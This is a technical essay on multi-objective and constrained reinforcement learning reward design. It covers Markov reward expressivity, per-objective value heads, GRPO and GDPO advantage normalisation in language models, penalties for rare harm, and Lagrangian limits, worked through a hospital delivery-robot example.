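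Much of the dispute depends on whether the reward has this memory. In *Reward is enough*, the agent chooses its actions using its entire history, and the definition of reward doesn't limit it to the latest step. On that reading, Silver and colleagues are right that a scalar can represent an aversion to risk, or any other utility function that applies to each episode. Their critics' objection does hold for the rewards that engineers usually write, which have no memory. Even a reward with perfect memory can't express a hospital's preference for fairness only on average. The coin's expected reward is always halfway between those of North only and South only, so no scalar reward can rank it above both. The engineers could avoid this by treating a month as one episode, but the reward would then have to track a month of deliveries.

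### Which goals a reward without memory can express

The five axioms are hard to check against a real system. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives conditions that are easier to use. Whether one reward can stand for several objectives depends on what it means for a reward to express a goal. If the reward only has to make the desired policy optimal, one reward is enough for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The reward can be 0 for each action the policy would take and −1 for every other action. But to write such a reward, the engineers must already know the right policy.

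Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies in the same order as the goal does, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. The reward therefore has to rank the imperfect policies correctly too. This is a demanding standard, and someone who expects training to get very close to the optimum could accept a weaker one.

The earlier paper *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that in some environments, no Markov reward can express certain tasks. A simple example is the instruction to always go in the same direction. If always going left and always going right are both optimal, then under a Markov reward a policy that goes left in some places and right in others must be optimal too. The paper also gave efficient algorithms that detect when a task has no suitable Markov reward and construct one when it exists.

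Suppose a goal ranks policies by their expected returns $J_1, \dots, J_k$ on $k$ reward components. Skalse and Abate prove that if some scalar Markov reward gives the same ranking, then a weighted sum of the components does too. Engineers who have ruled out every weighted sum therefore don't need to look for another scalar Markov reward. The table applies this result to four common goals.

| Goal | When a scalar Markov reward can express it |
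|---|---|
| Put one objective first and use the others only to break ties | Only if every component that matters ranks policies in the same order or exactly the reverse |
| Maximise the worst-performing objective | Only if the same component is lowest for every policy |
| Meet as many targets as possible | Only if each target is met by every policy or by none |
| Reach a minimum on one objective, then maximise another | Only if both components rank policies identically, or no policy exceeds the minimum, or every policy reaches it |

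In each exception, the goal has become trivial or has collapsed into a single objective.

The proof represents each policy as a list of numbers, one for each combination of state and action, recording how often the policy is expected to take that action in that state, with later occasions discounted. Any expected return is then a weighted sum of these numbers, with the rewards as weights. If a scalar reward ranks policies exactly as the goal does, two policies that match on all of $J_1, \dots, J_k$ must get the same scalar score, because the goal depends only on those values. Policies can vary in enough directions that if the scalar score were not itself a weighted sum of $J_1, \dots, J_k$, some pair of policies would match on every component and still get different scores. The scalar score must therefore be such a weighted sum.

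The theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If a group and all its members rank options by expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The two wards are like two members of the group, and the hospital's concern for the worse-served ward is the kind of preference that a weighted sum leaves out.

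This first theorem is about expected returns, so it applies to the utility of the average return, whereas risk aversion depends on the returns of individual episodes. In Skalse and Abate's example, one policy always returns 5, and another returns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would choose the first. Economists usually model this preference with a utility function that flattens as the return grows, such as the square root. With the square root, the safe policy has a utility of about 2.24, and the gamble has an average utility of about 1.66.

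Skalse and Abate prove that no rewriting of the reward has the same effect as taking the square root of the return. Taking the square root of each reward, for example, doesn't work because four rewards of 1 would still add up to 4, whereas the square root of their total is 2. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The square root of a return doesn't have this form, and neither do the logarithmic, exponential and quadratic functions that economists also use.

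The proof uses trajectories made of only two kinds of step, such as waiting and delivering. With a discount factor of 0.5, the steps have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Choosing which steps are deliveries is like choosing the digits of a binary number, so deliveries can make up any share of the total weight. Both returns change linearly with that share. The same holds for any two kinds of step, which gives enough trajectories to compare the two returns everywhere. Since the returns tie on exactly the same trajectories, they can differ only in scale and by a constant.

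The theorem covers all conceivable trajectories, including some that a particular environment may not allow. If there is only one way to reach each state, the state reveals everything that has happened, and a reward can apply any utility function to the total. Skalse and Abate consider this a poor way around the theorem, since the engineers would need detailed knowledge of the environment and could not reuse the reward elsewhere. But engineers can create much the same situation by adding the running totals to the state. A robot that has collected four samples from North is then in a different state from one that has collected none, and the reward can equal the change in utility without any other memory. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) cites recent work that uses a similar technique for goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

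### Why the agent may need rewards after training ends

If the state includes the totals of the rewards collected so far, the agent has to keep receiving rewards for as long as it runs, because its policy depends on those totals. An ordinary agent needs rewards only while it learns, so once engineers freeze its policy, they can switch the reward off without changing how it behaves. Vamplew and Foale (2026) say in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that earlier research had overlooked this difference.

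Their example has two objectives, and the utility of an episode is the smaller of the two total rewards. The first step gives a reward of either (4, 0) or (0, 4), each with probability one half. The agent then chooses between an action that gives (4, 0) and one that gives (0, 4). If it can see the first reward, it chooses the opposite one and finishes every episode with (4, 4), a utility of 4. If it can't, it repeats the first reward half the time and finishes those episodes with (8, 0) or (0, 8), a utility of 0. Its average utility is then 2, and no policy that ignores the first reward can do better.

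One remedy is a reward model, a program that predicts the reward from the state and action. This is easier to build than a model of human preferences because the engineers can train it on the true rewards they recorded while training the agent. But the model predicts the average reward, which for the first step is (2, 2). The agent never encountered that total in training and can't use it to decide which payment to choose next.

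Vamplew and Foale then add a safe alternative at the start, which always leads to a total of (3, 3). An agent that can see its rewards should ignore this alternative, because 4 is better than 3, but an agent that will have to work from predictions should take it.

| Rewards during training | Rewards after deployment | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 4 in every episode |
| Real | Predicted | 2 on average |
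| Predicted | Predicted | 3 in every episode |

An engineering team might by default train with the best information available and substitute predictions later, as in the middle row. This gives the worst result of the three. If the real rewards will not be available after deployment, the team should build the reward model first and train the agent on its predictions.

The problem does not arise in video games or online trading, where the system that supplied the rewards in training is still available after deployment. A policy also does not need the running totals if they are the same every time the agent reaches a given state, as in a deterministic environment, or if rewards arrive only at the end of an episode. Some algorithms, though, use the running total to choose each action even in a deterministic environment. When the owner cares about the utility of the average, the totals should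 consist of expected rewards, so a reward model can supply them both in training and after deployment.

Physical robots are the harder case. Vamplew and Foale mention robots that learned to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids, for which engineers installed thermal cameras, motion-capture equipment and accelerometers to calculate the reward. Removing this equipment does not harm an agent with an ordinary scalar reward, but an agent that depends on its running totals would lose part of its input if the equipment were removed or one of the instruments failed. An agent trained in a simulator may have received rewards based on quantities that nobody can measure in a real building.

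The hospital's robots can count blood samples themselves, so a policy that looks after the worse-served ward could run indefinitely. Patients' comfort would be harder to track. If the engineers measured it with extra cameras during a trial and then removed them, the robots would have to predict it from their own sensors. How much this matters depends on what those sensors can detect. In Vamplew and Foale's example, the first reward is random and nothing else the agent observes reveals it, so the predictions are useless for the next choice. A robot that can see a patient step back in alarm has more information to predict from.

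## How can an agent be trained on several rewards at once?

The simplest way to train an agent on several reward components is to add them up at every step, so that any standard algorithm can learn from the total. Other methods keep the components separate until the agent chooses an action or training updates the policy. The methods differ in what an owner can change later without retraining from scratch.

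### A value estimate for each component

The estimate of future return that many algorithms learn is called a value function. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, split this estimate into parts. If the reward is the sum of $n$ components, their neural network has $n$ outputs, called heads, and each head estimates the future return from one component. The agent adds the estimates and takes the action with the highest sum:

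$$Q(s,a) = Q_1(s,a) + Q_2(s,a) + \dots + Q_n(s,a).$$

Using a separate head for each reward component makes learning easier because each component usually depends on only part of the state. A robot's energy use depends on its speed and load but hardly at all on which nurse is waiting, so the energy head has less to learn than a single head that estimates everything.

The researchers tested the method on Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts, with a separate reward for each object. Their agent scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier algorithm. It had a lot of help, including a program that extracted the position of every object from the screen. A standard algorithm with similar inputs scored only 2,423, so the inputs alone don't explain the result. In a simpler task, collecting fruit on a grid, the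 method with separate heads did clearly better than the standard one, even though both used the same network.

However, the sum of the heads can be wrong. During training, the target for head $k$ is

$$y_k = r_k + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The target uses whichever next action is best for component $k$ alone, but the agent can take only one action. Suppose a robot can drive to a junction and then fetch ten blood samples from North or ten from South, but not both. The North head values the junction at 10 and so does the South head, which makes 20, although the robot will collect only ten samples. If another route would bring in six samples from each ward, the robot will wrongly prefer the junction. van Seijen and colleagues accept that their policy is generally not optimal, in exchange for easier learning. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional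 Reward Functions* (2021) describes a later variant in which every head uses the action that is best for the sum. Both heads then value the junction for the same choice of ward, and the total is 10.

Separate heads also don't remove the problem of scale. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers multiplied the estimate for a ghost by −1,000 and the estimate for a pellet by 10. The agent improved until it was scoring about 10,000 points and then got worse. When only a few pellets remained, the ghost values were so much larger than the pellet values that the agent kept away from the ghosts instead of finishing the level. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the estimates for objects that earn points to between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost multiplier to −10.

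### Limiting how far each objective can move the policy

Scale causes trouble whenever objectives have different units. If the hospital's engineers switched from kilowatt-hours to watt-hours, every energy figure would become 1,000 times larger, and the old weight on energy would dominate the reward. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, designed a method in which units don't matter. It repeats three steps:

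1. Estimate a separate value function $Q_k$ for each objective. Every estimate assumes that the agent will follow its current policy, which avoids the error at the junction.
2. For each objective, work out how the policy would change if that objective were the only one. The new probability of each action is
$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right),$$
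so actions with a high value become more likely. The algorithm chooses $\eta_k$ so that $q_k$ differs from the old policy by no more than a limit $\epsilon_k$, on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions called KL divergence.
3. Train one new policy to match all the $q_k$ as closely as possible, with a further limit on the total change.

The owner sets the limits $\epsilon_k$ instead of weights. An objective with a larger limit has more influence on the policy, and a limit of 0 removes its influence entirely. If the energy figures become 1,000 times larger, $\eta_k$ does too, so $Q_k/\eta_k$ stays the same.

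In a small test with three actions and two objectives, the researchers multiplied the rewards for the first objective by 20. The weighted-sum method switched to the best action for the first objective, even when that objective had a weight of 0.1 and the second had 0.9. The new method's policies didn't change. The researchers then trained a simulated humanoid to run fast while using little energy, and compared the two methods by hypervolume, where higher is better. The new method scored 5.9 million and the weighted sum 5.0 million. When the energy penalty was ten times larger, the new method scored 69 million and the weighted sum 26 million.

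Much of the benefit came from the separate value functions. When the researchers replaced them with one estimate of the weighted total, the weighted-sum method's hypervolume fell from 26 million to 2.2 million. The limits helped less when objectives barely conflicted. When the task was to copy recorded human movement, with five mostly compatible objectives, the weighted sum had the larger hypervolume. However, Abdolmaleki and colleagues considered some of its policies undesirable because they gave one objective too much or too little priority.

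Limits are harder to set than weights when the owner knows what something is worth. A hospital that knows the price of electricity can use it as a weight, but has no simple way to convert it into a value of $\epsilon_k$. Multiplying the penalty for an injury by 1,000 would also leave the policy unchanged, whether the engineers meant to change the units or to treat injuries as more serious.

### A policy that takes the weights as input

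An owner who isn't sure of the weights may want to try several. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, train a single network to handle every possible set of weights. The network receives the state and the weights, and it estimates a vector return for each action. After training, the owner enters a set of weights and gets the matching policy.

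At the hospital, Fast scores higher than Careful when each unit of energy subtracts one delivery from the score. When each unit subtracts 1.5 deliveries, Careful scores higher, with 88 − 15 = 73 against 100 − 30 = 70 for Fast. A well-trained network would drive like Fast at the first setting and like Careful at the second.

Old records can serve for any weights, so the algorithm takes a stored step, draws a set of weights $\omega$ at random, and computes the target

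$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \omega^*), \qquad (a^*, \omega^*) = \arg\max_{a,\,\omega'}\ \omega^{\top} \mathbf{Q}(s', a, \omega').$$

The search covers other weights $\omega'$ as well as actions. Suppose the network has learned careful driving only while training with an energy weight of 2. When it trains with a weight of 1.5, the search finds that careful driving would score 73 instead of 70 and uses that estimate. An earlier method searched only over actions, so it had to learn careful driving again for each set of weights. In the video game Super Mario Bros., with weights chosen at random, the new method did about twice as well on average as the earlier one.

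The network can also infer a user's weights from a few episodes that provide only a total score. Yang and colleagues give the example of a virtual assistant whose users may want short or detailed answers. But the method assumes a weighted sum, so it can't select compromises that no weights favour, such as Shared.

An agent learning for many sets of reward weights normally acts on many of them, which could be unsafe in a corridor full of patients. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by having the agent act only on its normal reward. They store the reward components separately and recalculate the reward with other weights during training. In one version, about half the updates use the normal weights, and the rest multiply each weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4.

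This improved performance on the normal reward by about 10 per cent across 23 simulated control tasks. It also made the agents easier to redirect to other objectives, such as running at a different speed. On three tasks with such objectives, the average score without further training rose from 0.26 to 0.58. The agents did worse when the requested behaviour was further from the normal task, because they had less relevant experience to learn from.

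Because this version multiplies the weights, a weight of 0 stays at 0. If the hospital logged near misses but gave them no weight, the engineers could not use this version to make the robots more careful later. They would have to give near misses a small weight from the start or use the paper's other version, which trains on several complete reward functions.

A single network may also struggle if different weights require very different behaviour. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) trains a small set of policies instead. The algorithm assigns each episode to the policy that should do best with that episode's weights, and updates only that policy. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, the method beat the strongest alternative by 4.3 per cent.

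They also measure how much the objectives conflict by comparing the situations and actions that arise under each policy in the set. The coefficient $\Gamma$ is 0 if one policy suits all weights, and at most $K-1$ for a set of $K$ policies. Their upper bound on the reward lost during learning is proportional to $\sqrt{1+\Gamma}$, so four policies with nothing in common could double it.

### What a new weight or a new objective costs

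| Design | Changing a weight | Adding an objective |
|---|---|---|
| Separate value estimates | Takes effect immediately, but the estimates may need updating | One more head, while the others can stay |
| Limits on each objective's influence | A new training run with different limits | Another value estimate, another limit and a new training run |
| Weights as an input | No training, if the new weights resemble those used in training | A larger network input and output, and more training for the whole network |

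If an agent has separate value heads, whether it needs an update after the weights change depends on what the heads estimate. If they estimate returns under the current policy, choosing actions with the new weights produces a different policy, whose returns will differ from those estimates. The new policy should still be better than the old one under the new weights if the estimates were accurate. The engineers can then estimate the new policy's returns and improve it again.

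Adding a head can be routine. The Ms. Pac-Man agent created one whenever it found a pellet in a new place. In all three designs, most of the work of adding an objective may be getting the data. For example, the hospital may want quieter nights. If its robots have always recorded their speed and motor load, the engineers may be able to estimate the noise of past shifts and train on those. If they need microphones, they have to collect new data. Old logs would help least with collisions, because they contain so few.

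### Comparing responses in language models

Developers of language models can also score actions with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value model. By contrast, *proximal policy optimization*, a widely used algorithm, keeps four models in memory when it trains on human preferences, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024): the policy, a reference model that keeps the policy from drifting too far, a reward model and a value model. GRPO became popular for training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

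For each prompt, the language model writes a group of $G$ responses. If response $j$ has a total reward of $r_j$, its advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, by an amount that depends on the size of the advantage. A cap keeps any single update from changing the policy too much.

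Developers usually add several rewards together before calculating the advantage. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that this erases some of the differences between responses. Suppose the model writes two responses, and each can earn 1 for a correct answer and 1 for the right format. If the first earns nothing and the second earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.71 gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response earns both rewards instead, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. Training pushes the model equally hard in both cases, even though a response that earns both rewards is better than one that earns only one.

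Their remedy, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

$$A_j = w_1 \frac{r_{1j} - \operatorname{mean}(r_1)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1)} + \dots + w_n \frac{r_{nj} - \operatorname{mean}(r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_n)}.$$

When both rewards have a weight of 1, a response that earns one more reward than its rival still has an advantage of 0.71, but a response that earns both when its rival earns neither has an advantage of 1.41. GDPO then normalises these sums across the whole batch of prompts so that updates don't grow as developers add rewards.

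Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also separate the two cases, giving them advantages of 0.5 and 1. Some developers already do this for other reasons. But when Liu and colleagues tried it on a task that involved calling software tools, the model never learned the required format.

They compared GRPO and GDPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming. The table gives some of the results as percentages. AIME is a mathematics competition, and a response counts as too long if it exceeds 4,000 tokens.

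| Test | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| AIME, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Too long | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME, 7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Too long | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| CodeContests programming, 7-billion-parameter model | Tests passed | 65.6 | 65.6 |
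| | Too long | 19.3 | 15.8 |
| | Programs with bugs | 3.9 | 2.5 |

GDPO did at least as well as GRPO on every measure here, but GRPO was slightly more accurate on some other mathematics tests. GDPO also didn't raise either model's AIME accuracy above its level before this training, which was 29.8 per cent for one model and 55.4 per cent for the other. It did make the responses much shorter, and it lost less accuracy than GRPO did. All the models were small, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

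### When one reward is much easier than another

In the mathematics experiments, the models learned to write short responses much faster than they learned to write correct ones. Under both methods, the length reward reached nearly its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell at first. Liu and colleagues tried reducing the weight on the length reward for the 7-billion-parameter model. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 had little effect on length, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

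They had more success with a conditional reward, which pays for a short response only if the answer is also correct:

| Response | Separate rewards | Conditional reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

With separate rewards, the model can get as much reward by giving up early as by solving the problem at length. The condition removes that option. With GDPO, it raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above its level before training, but the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent and the share of overlong responses from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent. The weights also became more useful, because lowering the weight on length now allowed responses to lengthen gradually.

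Google's recommender used a similar rule, giving no reward for engagement that was unlikely to satisfy the user. Such a rule requires judging the harder objective in each case, which is simple for a mathematics problem with a known answer. It also does little to prevent rare harm. If the hospital rewarded deliveries only on shifts without a serious collision, Fast's average return would barely fall, and training would still select Fast over Careful.

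### Criticisms of GDPO

Several papers from mid-2026 accept that GRPO loses information but also criticize GDPO. The first problem is that GDPO can amplify noise. Once a model has nearly mastered a reward, the responses in a group differ only slightly on it, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies those differences. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which random variation of 0.05 becomes an advantage of 1.41, close to the 1.73 that comes from a real difference on another reward.

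Their method, SAW, weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean across the batch. On tool calling with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO was 36.3 per cent accurate, GDPO 35.6 per cent, and GDPO with SAW 36.6 per cent. With a smaller model, GRPO reached 32.6 per cent, GDPO 33.8 per cent, and GDPO with SAW 34.0 per cent. These differences are small, but GDPO's lower accuracy than GRPO on the larger model shows that it isn't always an improvement.

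*GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out a second problem, which is that opposing advantages can cancel. In an example from the original GDPO paper, three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on another. Every total is 1, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. GDPO's separate advantages are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which add up to zero for each response when the rewards have equal weights, so GDPO has nothing to learn from either.

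GD²PO leaves out responses whose advantages conflict. A strict version drops any response with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another, while a milder version drops it only if most of the signal would cancel. Both give less weight to prompts where few responses remain. GD²PO reportedly outperforms GRPO and GDPO on tool calling and on balancing helpfulness with safety. But the strict rule is worrying for safety because it drops responses that are unusually helpful but also harmful, so the model isn't discouraged from writing them again.

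Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, object to fixed weights. They multiply each objective's weight by $(1-s)^{\gamma}$, where $s$ is its average reward as a share of the possible range and $\gamma$ here controls the strength of the effect. An objective therefore counts for less as it approaches its maximum. On mathematics problems, their method gave more correct answers than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, though each configuration was trained only once. They acknowledge that the method does not protect an objective the model has already met.

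### What normalisation does to a penalty for rare harm

Normalising rewards also limits how much a large penalty can achieve. Suppose that $G-1$ responses in a group have the same reward and one harmful response has a reward lower by a penalty $P$. The harmful response is then $P(G-1)/G$ below the mean, and each of the others is $P/G$ above it. If the standard deviation divides by $G-1$, as in the GDPO example, its square is

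$$\frac{1}{G-1}\left[\left(\frac{P(G-1)}{G}\right)^2 + (G-1)\left(\frac{P}{G}\right)^2\right] = \frac{P^2}{G},$$

so the standard deviation is $P/\sqrt{G}$. The advantage of the harmful response is therefore

$$A = -\frac{P(G-1)/G}{P/\sqrt{G}} = -\frac{G-1}{\sqrt{G}},$$

and the penalty has disappeared. For a group of eight, the advantage is about −2.47, whether $P$ is 1 or 1 million. Some implementations divide by $G$ instead of $G-1$, which gives $-\sqrt{G-1}$, or about −2.65. This result follows from the formula and doesn't come from a reported experiment.

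A response that injures someone would therefore count no more than a response with a formatting mistake if each was the only bad one in its group. Developers usually make a rare event influence training by giving it a penalty large enough to affect the average return. In GRPO, normalisation cancels the size of the penalty, while the event remains just as rare. A large penalty also shrinks the differences in advantage among the other seven responses. With a penalty of 1,000, a difference of 1 in their rewards changes the advantage by only about 0.003.

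GDPO preserves the differences on the other rewards, but its advantage for safety alone is still −2.47. Developers can make it more negative by raising the weight on safety, because GDPO applies weights after normalising within the group. The later normalisation across the batch also limits the size of the advantage, but the limit is much higher. In a batch of 512 prompts with eight responses each, a single harmful response could have an advantage of about −60.

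Methods that reduce the weight of mastered rewards could make rare failures even harder to train away. Suppose a safety reward is 1 for a harmless response and 0 for a harmful one, and 1 response in 1,000 is harmful. The average reward is 0.999, so safety looks almost mastered. With $\gamma = 1$, the rule in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* multiplies safety's weight by 0.001, but multiplies the weight of an objective that the model meets half the time by 0.5. SAW would give safety about a thirtieth of that objective's weight. Neither paper tests such a case.

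Another option is to keep serious harm out of the normalised sum. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a language model that practises conversations with a simulated dementia patient. The algorithm ranks the conversations in each group on several rewards, including progress with the patient's care and changes in distress. A separate language model checks each conversation for safety violations, such as giving the patient permission to do something dangerous. If it finds one, the algorithm sets the conversation's advantage to a fixed negative number, $-\lambda$, regardless of its other scores.

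The developers choose $\lambda$ directly, so normalisation doesn't shrink it. Song and colleagues state that an unsafe conversation always has a lower advantage than any safe one in its group. By their formulas, a safe conversation that ranks last on everything can have an advantage of −5, so the claim holds only if $\lambda$ is greater than 5. The veto also works only if the model produces a violation during training and the judge notices it. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is unsafe, only about 1 in 125 groups of eight will contain an unsafe conversation.

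## Should a catastrophe carry a penalty or be kept under a limit?

If the training algorithm does not cancel the size of a penalty, as GRPO does, the hospital can subtract a number from the return whenever a robot injures someone. The number has to be larger than most people would guess. A penalty of 1,000 wipes out more than twelve shifts of return, yet Fast still averages 80 − 1 = 79 and Careful averages 78 − 0.01 = 77.99. Fast earns 2 more points per shift and has 0.00099 more serious collisions, so the two policies tie when the penalty is

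$$P = \frac{80 - 78}{0.001 - 0.00001} = \frac{2}{0.00099} \approx 2{,}020 .$$

Training selects Careful only if a collision costs more than this.

### What the price means

If the hospital runs Fast instead of Careful long enough to cause one extra collision, it gets about 12,121 extra deliveries and uses about 10,101 extra units of energy. The figure of 2,020 is the difference between those two numbers, not a judgement about what an injury is worth. A different pair of policies would tie at a different penalty. Suppose the engineers find a third policy that earns 79 and has a collision in 1 shift in 10,000. With a penalty just above 2,020, it would be chosen over Careful, although it injures ten times as many people. Careful would be chosen over it only if the penalty were above about 11,100.

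It is safer to set the penalty by deciding how bad an injury is before looking at the policies. The hospital could measure this in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest for driving. If a delivery is worth $5 and a serious injury costs $500,000, the penalty is 100,000. Fast then averages −20 and Careful 77.

A single penalty for every collision is still crude. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out that the usual flat penalty in driving research is the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. It is also hard to interpret, because its effect depends on the size of the other rewards. One alternative they describe multiplies the penalty by 0.5 plus the square of the speed. With speed in metres per second, a robot moving at 2 would lose six times as much as one moving at 0.5.

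### Two tests of a crash penalty

Designers of driving rewards have often set the penalty for a crash far too low. Knox and colleagues could calculate returns for nine of the ten publications they studied closely. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher return.

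The hospital's reward also fails this test, because a robot running Fast that injures someone halfway through a shift has already earned about 40, while a parked robot earns 0.

The second test asks how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. Let $p$ be the probability that a trip succeeds. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} .$$

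At that point the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every crash. It also covers half a trip before crashing, so for trips of length $D$,

$$\text{distance per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) D .$$

In the earlier example, a safe drive earns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The equation gives $p = 5/6$, or five successful trips per crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 55 kilometres.

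Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with police-reported crash rates for human drivers. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as they estimated for such drivers and still be acceptable. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game. The estimate for drunk teenagers is also rough, because it multiplies the teenage crash rate by a general figure for the effect of alcohol, but a 2,000-fold gap leaves a lot of room for error.

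The test also shows that a penalty of 2,020 is too low for the hospital, even though it separates Fast from Careful. At that penalty, a robot as productive as Fast could injure someone in 1 shift in 25 before its average return fell to 0. If the hospital would rather park such a robot than accept more than one injury in 10,000 shifts, the penalty has to be 80 × 10,000 = 800,000. Fast then averages −720 and Careful 70.

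### Would a heavy penalty teach the robot never to move?

A robot at the start of training may hit someone once in 100 shifts. With a penalty of 800,000, its reward would average about −7,900 per shift, so it could learn to stand still long before it learned to drive carefully. Some designers might therefore prefer a smaller penalty that lets the robot gather experience.

Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or use shaping rewards kept separate from the true reward. They also object that a lenient penalty, one that discourages collisions without stopping the car from driving, depends on how well the car currently drives, so it would have to rise as the car improved. The true reward describes the task and shouldn't change with the driver's skill. They propose writing down the true penalty first, training with a smaller one, and raising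 it gradually to the true value. The discount is gone by the end of training, so it cannot change which policy is best.

This works well in a simulator. On a real ward, collisions would happen while the penalties were lenient, so the hospital would need the good starting policy.

### From a price to a limit

An owner who can't put a price on an injury may still be able to say how many are too many. The standard way to write this down is a constrained Markov decision process, which adds costs and limits to the usual states, actions and rewards. If $C_k(\pi)$ is the expected total of cost $k$ under policy $\pi$, and $d_k$ is the limit on it, the problem is

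$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_k(\pi) \le d_k, \quad k = 1, \dots, K .$$

The cost is 1 for a serious collision and 0 otherwise. Suppose the hospital sets the limit at one collision per 50,000 shifts, or $d = 0.00002$. Fast breaks the limit and Careful meets it.

Many algorithms enforce such a limit by turning it back into a price. They subtract a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

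$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy has room to spare. At any given price, the agent is learning from an ordinary reward with a penalty in it, so standard algorithms still work. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason why limits on the expected total are so popular.

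In the hospital, the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0 and training produces Fast. Fast exceeds the limit the owner chose by 0.00098 collisions per shift, so the algorithm raises the multiplier. Once it passes 2,020, Careful has the higher score and training switches to it. Careful is 0.00001 below the limit, so the multiplier slowly falls until Fast scores higher again. The multiplier therefore settles around 2,020, the same figure as before, where the two policies tie.

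The method can also show that a limit is very strict. If the hospital allowed only one collision in 500,000 shifts, even Careful would break the limit, and the penalty would rise to 7.8 million. At that penalty, a parked robot scores as well as Careful, and the robots could work only one shift in five.

Some implementations cap the multiplier, as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does in an experiment with a small language model. A cap below 2,020 would leave the hospital with Fast, no matter how long training continued.

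### What a limit on the average permits

A limit of one collision per 50,000 shifts does not rule out Fast. It only limits how often the hospital can use it. If Fast runs a share $w$ of the shifts, the limit holds as long as

$$0.001\,w + 0.00001\,(1 - w) \le 0.00002, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w \le \frac{0.00001}{0.00099} \approx 0.0101 .$$

The best solution uses Fast in about 1 per cent of shifts, because that yields slightly more reward than using Careful every time. Patients on those shifts face 100 times the usual risk. The multiplier produces the same proportion during training. It rises 98 times faster under Fast than it falls under Careful, so about one update in 99 uses Fast. If the engineers stop training and keep the latest policy, they will probably get Careful but might get Fast.

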